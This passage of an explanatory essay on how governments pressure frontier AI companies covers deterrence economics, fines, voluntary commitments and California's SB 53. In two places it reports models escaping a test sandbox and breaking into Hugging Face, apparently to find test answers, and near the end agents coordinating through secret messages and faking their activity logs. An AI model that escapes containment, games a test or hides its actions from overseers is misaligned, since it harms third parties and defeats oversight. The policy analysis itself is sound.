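# How Government Can Press AI Companies to Serve the Public Interest, and What Limits That Pressure

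## Why would AI companies need pressure to serve the public?

A small group of companies builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments have begun to use laws, investigations and their own purchasing to influence these companies' behavior. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and some laws define the term by the computing power used in training and the company's revenue. The group is small because the work is expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that producing such a model takes very large amounts of data and computing, and that a single model can then power many different products. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades nine developers: Anthropic,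 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France.

"The public interest" has no agreed definition in AI policy, but most uses of the phrase cover some mixture of four things: the safety of third parties, honest information about what a model can do and where it fails, fair treatment of the people it affects, and a share in the benefits. All four appear in the commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. The companies promised to test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, tell governments and each other what they found, and guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to report limitations publicly, study bias, privacy and risks to children, and use AI on problems like early cancer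 detection.

People rank these goods differently. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Experts also disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Some people put national strength first. President Trump has argued that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and both sides could say they were serving the public. Pressure on a company therefore always favors somebody's ranking. The case for having any pressure at all is more general and starts from the company's incentives.

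### Where private incentives fall short

A company that harms its own customers tends to lose them, but it has less to lose when the harm falls on others, which economists call an externality. OpenAI disclosed a clear example in July 2026, from a test of how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The test ran inside a sandbox (an environment sealed off from the open internet). According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI tools, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself,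 days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. A company that considers only its own finances when deciding how tightly to seal such a test will ignore any damage to others that it doesn't expect to pay for.

Outsiders also know much less than the company does. As of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. The others may have had no such incidents or may have kept them quiet, and a customer who wants to reward the careful company can't tell which. A company that discloses incidents can even look worse than one that hides them. The Future of Life Institute's graders also had to assume that official company reports were truthful.

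Even the company may not know how risky its models are. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk of weapons misuse is low, but that passing does not show the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

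Another reason is that AI companies race each other to release models. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model and could spend three months testing it first. The numbers here are invented, in units of $100 million. A release earns 10, and testing costs 2. If only one company skips testing, it gets to market first and takes 4 from its rival. Each untested release also risks an accident that would scare customers away from both companies, costing each of them 3 on average.

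| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 11 |
| **A skips the test** | A earns 11, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B tests, A earns 11 by skipping and 8 by testing. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 1 by testing. Either way, A earns 3 more by skipping. The same is true for B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma: both skip and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 8 each by testing. The table also leaves out everyone else. If bystanders lose an average of 5 from each untested release, they lose 10 when both A and B skip, but no figure in the table changes.

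A promise between A and B to test is fragile because each gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 3 for skipping tests would make testing the better choice for both, and each would earn 8 and incur no penalty. This helps explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

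The outcome depends heavily on the figures, though. By skipping the test, A saves the 2 it would cost and gains another 4 from customers won or kept. If an accident cost the company responsible more than 6, both companies would test without a rule. People who trust the market to discipline AI developers are in effect betting that this cost is large.

### What companies do unforced

AI companies have taken some steps toward safety that no law required. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also put off its stock market listing while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI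 rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Companies that depend on a few hundred scarce researchers also have reason to listen when those researchers sign petitions.

The most developed voluntary measure is the company safety policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, and it switched those filters on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the idea. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the filters and the rivals' policies do exist.

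Investors push AI companies away from serving the public. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* for the Council on Foreign Relations. AI stocks fell in the week after the two companies' chief executives called for a slower pace.

### The record of voluntary commitments

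The 2023 White House commitments are the best test of how AI companies act when nobody enforces their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded exactly as in the text, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

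The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Protection of model weights came out worst, at 17%, with eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this, a figure that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.)

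These scores can understate or overstate what companies do. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may guard its weights well and sensibly say little about it. The commitment on marking AI-made audio and images scored 92% partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The study also cannot establish whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. The individual indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, and none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

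Companies have since weakened the promises that were hardest to keep. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 16 companies pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. As legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, these four and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute's graders often found no measurable thresholds or independent audits in them. No company scored above C+. The institute is also an advocate, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered its survey, but anyone can check the changes to the pause pledges in the companies' own documents.

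Anthropic's is the clearest. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In the remaining case, a close race against a careless rival, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This case corresponds to the right-hand column of the table above, where B skips the test.

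Anthropic openly cites a "collective action problem" as its reason. If one developer stops while others go on, it argues, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, but it is incomplete. In the example, one careful company still halves the harm to bystanders. Its caution would make the world less safe only if the customers and influence it gave up went to companies whose models do more damage than its own would have done. That might be true, but any company in a race would want to believe it.

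### The case against regulating

Companies' weak incentives to serve the public do not show that a government would do better. If a rule delays a useful medical model by three months, the regulator does not count the harm to patients who would have benefited, just as the company did not count the harm to bystanders. A regulator also takes far more blame for an accident than for a cure that came late.

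A second worry is cost, which weighs more heavily on smaller companies. Compliance work that costs $10 million a year is a tenth of one percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and a fifth for one that earns $50 million. Strict rules can therefore protect the large companies they target. When Amodei proposed in June 2026 that government should be able to block dangerous AI releases, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic does ask in its policy that rules spare smaller developers unnecessary burden, and lawmakers can do that by covering only the largest models. But Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, partly because a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

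A rule can also apply to one competitor but not another. If only A faces a penalty for skipping, A tests, B skips, and A earns 1 in the table. Much of the American argument about China follows this reasoning.

How heavily to weigh these objections is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that both the voluntary and the mandatory policies were too recent for anyone to have tested much of either. The objections also bear more heavily on some rules than on others: a duty to publish a document delays very little, while a duty to wait for permission could delay a great deal. Governments have these main means of pressure, several of them backed by fines:

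- Disclosure laws make a company publish or report information without prescribing how safe its product must be.
- Inspection and recall powers let a regulator demand documents, examine a model and order it off the market.
- Pre-release approval keeps a model from release until a public authority permits it.
- Private lawsuits let people who have suffered harm claim damages from the developer.
- Attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states, and consumer regulators can act against deceptive or unfair conduct under existing law.
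- Procurement, meaning buying by government, lets an agency write conditions into its contracts.

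## How large must a penalty be to change a company's conduct?

In the example of the two racing companies, a penalty of more than 3, or $300 million, was enough to make both of them test their models. The example assumed that a company that skipped the test would always pay. Real regulators miss violations, lose cases and settle for less, so a company that thinks only about money will consider the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that a regulator or court imposes it. This can be far smaller than the figure in the law.

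### The deterrence formula

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of rule-breaking in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, Becker (1974) assumes that people break a rule when they expect to benefit more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. He counts tax evasion and traffic offenses as crimes, and his reasoning carries over easily to companies.

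For a company that cares only about its average profit, the model reduces to a line of arithmetic. Call the gain from breaking a rule G, the penalty F, and the probability of having to pay it p. Breaking the rule brings in G and costs F with probability p, so on average it is worth G − pF. The company obeys when this is negative:

pF > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

The penalty must be more than twice the gain if authorities penalize one violation in two, and more than ten times the gain if they penalize one in ten. In the racing example, a p of 0.1 would raise the necessary penalty from $300 million to $3 billion.

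A government can therefore raise either the fine or the probability of imposing it. A fine of $2 billion with a probability of 0.1 has the same expected value as a fine of $400 million with a probability of 0.5. Becker saw that rare, very large fines could save the government money, because inspectors and courts are expensive and writing a larger fine into a statute costs almost nothing. But judges and juries may be reluctant to convict if the punishment seems too harsh. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a $2 billion fine deters a startup with $100 million no more than a $100 million fine would. Even if a company could pay either fine, the rare $2 billion fine and the more likely $400 million fine deter it equally only if it is indifferent to risk. Becker cited studies of seven US felonies in which the probability of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the punishment.

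A penalty can also be too large. Becker asked how many offenses a society should tolerate, since some violations benefit the offender more than they harm everyone else, and enforcement is expensive. If the expected penalty far exceeds the harm, companies that are unsure what the law allows may hold back useful products.

### What the maximum fines amount to

Suppose a frontier developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, could gain $200 million by breaking a rule, and would be penalized for one such violation in ten. The gain is roughly two weeks' revenue from a model that brings in a tenth of the company's total, so it could represent releasing that model two weeks early instead of finishing the tests, though the extra profit would be smaller than the extra revenue. To deter this company, F must exceed $2 billion.

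California's SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The imaginary company earns that in about ten minutes. Even if the state caught every violation, a $1 million penalty would deter only those worth less than that to the company.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For this company, 3% is $1.5 billion. With p at 0.1, the expected penalty is $150 million, which is still less than the gain.

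| Law | Maximum fine | For revenue of $50 billion | p needed to deter a gain of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Impossible with one violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | Above 0.13 |
| GDPR | 4% of turnover | $2 billion | Above 0.10 |
| Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | $3 billion | Above 0.07 |

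Outsiders rarely know G or p, and the answer moves a lot with both. The next table gives the penalty that F must exceed.

| Gain from the violation | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$50 million** | $1 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| **$200 million** | $4 billion | $2 billion | $800 million | $400 million |
| **$1 billion** | $20 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |

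The EU maximum is enough to outweigh a $50 million gain at every probability in the table. It outweighs a $200 million gain only at the two higher probabilities, and a $1 billion gain, about a week of the company's revenue, at none of them. California's cap makes more sense for small duties. A company that leaves a paragraph out of a safety document may save only a few days' work, and a modest penalty can outweigh that, but not if including the paragraph would have lost the company a large customer or delayed a release.

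A low cap per violation can also produce a large penalty if there are enough violations. New Mexico's consumer protection law allows at most $5,000 per violation, but in September 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed more than 43 million violations by misleading users. The total came to $219.5 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion, according to CNBC's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* (Vanian, 2026). Meta will appeal, and its chief legal officer said the state's approach made it "all but impossible to do business" there, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). But to reach $2 billion under California's AI law, the attorney general would have to prove 2,000 separate violations, which is hard to imagine for a duty to publish a few documents.

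Courts sometimes order penalties far below the legal maximum. In 2017 a federal court ordered the television company Dish Network to pay $168 million for telemarketing violations, when the theoretical maximum was more than $727 billion. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) cites the case. The three were members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and they were defending a settlement, so they had reason to choose a case that made litigation look unpromising. Still, a company should set F in the formula to the award it expects, and the legal maximum may be a poor guide to that.

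### What the formula leaves out

A fine may be the smaller part of a company's losses. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Suppose the EU supplies a fifth of the imaginary company's revenue, or $10 billion a year. Three months off the European market would cost it $2.5 billion in sales, well above the maximum fine. An investigation that delayed the new model by two weeks would wipe out the $200 million the company had hoped to gain by releasing it early. Bad publicity can add to the losses if customers or recruits go elsewhere.

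Fines also come out of shareholders' money, while the executive who approved the shortcut may already have collected a bonus. Personal liability closes that gap. American paper mills report their own water pollution, and an employee who falsifies a report can go to jail. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, tested whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was on site, as they would if they normally lied, and found no significant difference. (A mill that cleaned up quickly for the visit would have passed the test.)

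Many employees also want to obey the law whatever the odds of a fine. Becker's model accounts for this with a separate term for a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. Inside an AI company, such people can refuse an order, resign or report a violation, and reporting raises the odds of a fine for everyone else.

Delay, however, raises the penalty needed. New Mexico's case arose from the use of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, in the 2016 election, and the judgment came ten years later. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year would value a fine due in ten years at 39 cents on the dollar, so the $2 billion in the example would have to rise to $5.2 billion to have the same effect. Managers who think the next two years will decide who wins the AI race probably discount later fines even more steeply.

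### What fines did to paper mills

Measuring whether fines work is difficult because regulators usually see only the violations they catch. Shimshack and Ward largely avoided this problem by using monthly reports from 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. From 1988 to 1996, they counted 423 violations of the limits on two common pollutants. Over the same period, regulators made 2,132 inspections, took 44 formal actions short of a fine, such as notices of noncompliance, and issued 24 fines averaging $48,000.

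The researchers then estimated how a mill's chance of a violation changed with regulators' actions in its state over the previous two years. They adjusted for factors such as the mill's size and past emissions, and for regulators' habit of inspecting the worst mills more often. One additional fine cut violations across the whole state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had seen another mill fined, which improved almost as much as the fined mill itself. In the second year the reduction was about 27%. A crude comparison of years after a fine with other years gives a 62% reduction, so the result doesn't depend on the details of the statistical method.

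The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. Being fined apparently convinced the mills that their regulator was willing to punish, which in Becker's terms raised their estimate of p. The two results aren't quite comparable, though. Only 8 of the 23 regulators fined anyone for these pollutants in nine years, so one more fine was a much bigger change in a regulator's behavior than a 1% increase in the amount.

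Bad spells ending on their own are unlikely to explain most of the drop in violations, even if regulators tended to issue fines after such spells. Unusually bad spells faded within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

The 24 fines average about $2,700 for each of the 423 violations, which is very little for a large mill. Yet in a typical month about 98% of the mills were within their limits. Either the mills had very little to gain by exceeding the limits, or they cared about more than the fine. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator as possible consequences.

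Each mill had to measure its discharges against a numerical limit, so regulators learned of most violations and the main uncertainty was whether they would act. An AI regulator, by contrast, may never find out that a company cut a test short. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that paper mills owned by larger firms in the 1980s responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Frontier developers are large firms, so inspections alone may do little to change their conduct.

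Enforcement can also make companies do more than the law requires. In a later paper, Shimshack and Ward found that it led mills to keep their discharges further below legal limits, which makes sense for a mill whose discharges fluctuate and might accidentally exceed them. The extra reduction is good for the river. An AI company that kept a similar margin might test more thoroughly, but it might also withhold a harmless model.

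### Persuasion first, punishment later

Regulators often begin with a phone call or a letter. *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out a theory of this practice called the enforcement pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator explains the rule and asks the company to fix the problem. If the company ignores the request, the regulator moves up to a formal warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally the loss of the company's license. If the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion costs regulators little, and many companies will correct a mistake once somebody points it out. Punishing honest mistakes can also teach staff to tell the regulator as little as possible, which would be a serious loss in AI, where companies know so much more than the government.

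These steps work only if the last one is a credible threat. Suppose the last step is a fine of $1 million, and the company has $200 million at stake. It would rather pay than obey, so it has no reason to heed the warning that comes before the fine, or the polite request before that. The last step can also be too drastic to be credible. If a regulator's only serious weapon is to ban a model that millions of people use at work, the company may bet that the ban will never come.

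The number of steps before a fine also matters, because the regulator can give up at each one. If it must open an investigation, establish a violation and then impose a fine, and each step has a probability of one half once the previous one has happened, the probability of a fine is 0.125. The EU's maximum fine would then have an expected value of $187.5 million, slightly too little to deter the $200 million violation.

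Evidence from the paper mills gives some support to this reasoning. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal notices and orders, either on the mills that received them or on neighboring mills. They could have missed a modest effect because there were only 44 such actions, and they didn't study informal advice. Still, a company has little reason to fear a notice from an agency that seldom fines anyone.

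The AI Act's enforcement powers roughly form a pyramid, rising from requests for documents to fines and recall, while the civil penalty is the only sanction in O'Melveny's account of California's law. Starting with a warning works better for continuing violations, such as a mill's monthly pollution, which can stop when the warning arrives. A company that releases a model before finishing its tests has already got ahead of its rivals by then, and if a first offense brings only advice, the company gains from the violation without being penalized. A regulator needs to be able to skip the lower steps for violations of this kind.

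### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The FTC did escalate its enforcement against Facebook. In 2012 the company settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy, agreeing to an order that required a privacy program and an outside assessment every two years. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had broken the order, chiefly by letting app developers collect data about users' friends, even friends who had chosen stricter settings. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. Its 2018 revenue had been $55.8 billion, close to that of the imaginary AI company. Simons and colleagues put the penalty at about 9% of revenue and 23% of profit. That share of revenue was three times the AI Act's ceiling.

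Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. Investors may have feared something worse, or just been relieved to know the amount.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, whose penalty came to about $700 million a year over the seven years since the first order. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) objected that the majority had set the penalty (F in the formula) without citing any analysis of what Facebook gained from its violations (G). He noted that in a 2012 case against Google, the FTC had obtained more than five times the company's unjust gains. He also objected that the settlement gave Facebook's executives immunity and left its advertising business, which he saw as the cause of the violations, essentially unchanged.

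The majority replied that no court was likely to have awarded anything close to $5 billion. It also pointed to terms that a judge would probably not have imposed. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying with the required privacy program. A false certification would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Both sides may have been right, because the largest fine an agency can realistically obtain may still be smaller than G/p.

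The new order took effect in 2020. Three years later the FTC alleged that the company, by then Meta, had failed to comply with it fully. An independent assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy program, according to Axios' *The FTC wants to ban Meta from monetizing youth data* (2023). The agency proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and to pause new products until the assessor approved the program. Meta called this "a political stunt", IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data* reported. The two sides were still arguing over the settlement in November 2026, when a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

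The evidence does not show that the $5 billion fine achieved nothing. We can't observe how Facebook would have behaved without it, the FTC's later allegations are unproven, and New Mexico's $25 billion judgment grew out of a scandal that predates the settlement. The assessor's findings suggest that the oversight attached to the fine produced useful information. But a penalty of 9% of revenue did not resolve the FTC's concerns about the company's conduct, and when the agency sought stronger measures, Meta was able to delay them for years.

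State attorneys general later put more weight on changing the product. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by nearly every US state and territory that it had unlawfully collected children's data and hidden evidence that its apps were addictive. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the money mattered far less than the changes Meta agreed to make (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*). The changes include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Anyone with a teenager's account can check whether the app still works at 1 a.m., so a violation is much harder to hide than a weakness in a privacy program.

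## Do disclosure laws make AI companies safer?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a disclosure law for frontier developers. The laws require companies to write down how they manage the most serious risks, follow what they have written, and report certain accidents to the state.

Writing a policy down can change a company's conduct because other people can then hold the company to it. Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its safety policy risked little besides bad publicity, but now California can sue it. Publication also lets outsiders do some of the regulator's work. Researchers can compare a company's promises with its releases, journalists can report discrepancies, and investors who bought shares because of a false safety claim may have grounds to sue. Each additional reader slightly raises the chance that someone will notice a violation, which raises the expected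 penalty even if the maximum fine stays the same.

Lawmakers also hoped to learn from what companies disclosed. Ziosi (2026) describes their dilemma in *Trust but Verify*: rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. California trusted companies to design their own safety practices, made them disclose the evidence, and let government bodies check it. On this view, the law could succeed without changing any safety tests, as long as the state learned things it would not otherwise have known.

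### What California's law requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 as a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers carry most of the duties, and only they are liable for civil penalties, which spares startups. But a company that reached the same capability with less computing would not be covered at all. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, though only the legislature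 can change them.

The central duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

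- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must explain how it approaches thresholds but may set them wherever it likes. It must then comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and satisfy this part of the law by publishing the new version and an explanation.

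When a developer releases a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller developer must provide basic product information, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish a "system card" describing the tests of each new model, and a card that contains the required information meets the requirement.

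SB 53 does not require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally. A large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty like this gives a company a reason to assess less if it has to report only what its assessments find and the law sets no minimum for them. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring the company to describe in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, and to follow that framework.

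Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, a plain statement of what happened, why it qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* hosts the online portal for these reports, which the public can also use to file them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

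SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, since a company can hide an incident only if its employees keep quiet. A company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

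But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who discovers a violation while working on something else may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

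Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A company can face a penalty for failing to publish a document or report an incident, for breaking its own framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

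Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that all this "merely provides disclosure of intentions", but the law also requires companies to comply with their frameworks. However, each company decides how much its framework requires. If one company promises to test every model for 60 days, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both stop after 20 days, only the first has clearly broken the law. Penalties for broken promises therefore give companies a reason to promise less, and larger penalties would give them a stronger one. Even without SB 53, companies might have written the vague frameworks that the Future of Life Institute's graders criticized, but the law gave them little reason to write precise ones.

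### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was much tougher than the final law. It banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", IAPP reported.

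The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office to oversee the companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* shows that the duties to publish a framework and a transparency report closely resemble California's, so a company can probably use much the same documents in both states. That partly answers the complaint that state laws will burden companies with conflicting rules.

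Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction does, according to Dunne (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the auditor checks whether companies are complying with their own policies. An auditor can therefore catch a company that promised 60 days of testing and stopped after 20, but has little to check if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

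### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The duty to follow a published framework led to a dispute within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

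According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

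OpenAI also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found the wording unambiguous.

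OpenAI wrote the framework and ran the tests, which gives it a large advantage in any argument over what the framework required. In court, though, a judge would have to decide that question, because SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith but has no such exception for breaking a framework. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by rewriting the passage before the release and publishing the change with a justification.

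Disclosure worked in one respect, because it let an outside group compare two public documents and raise the alarm within about a week of the release. The attorney general's office then had to decide whether to act. It told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. If OpenAI did break its framework, the capped penalty would be far less than even a short delay to an important model could cost.

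### The Hugging Face breach

The incident-reporting duty faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

Later findings made the event look more serious. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, drawing on a report by the AI research nonprofit METR, described a swarm of agents that left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The company had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

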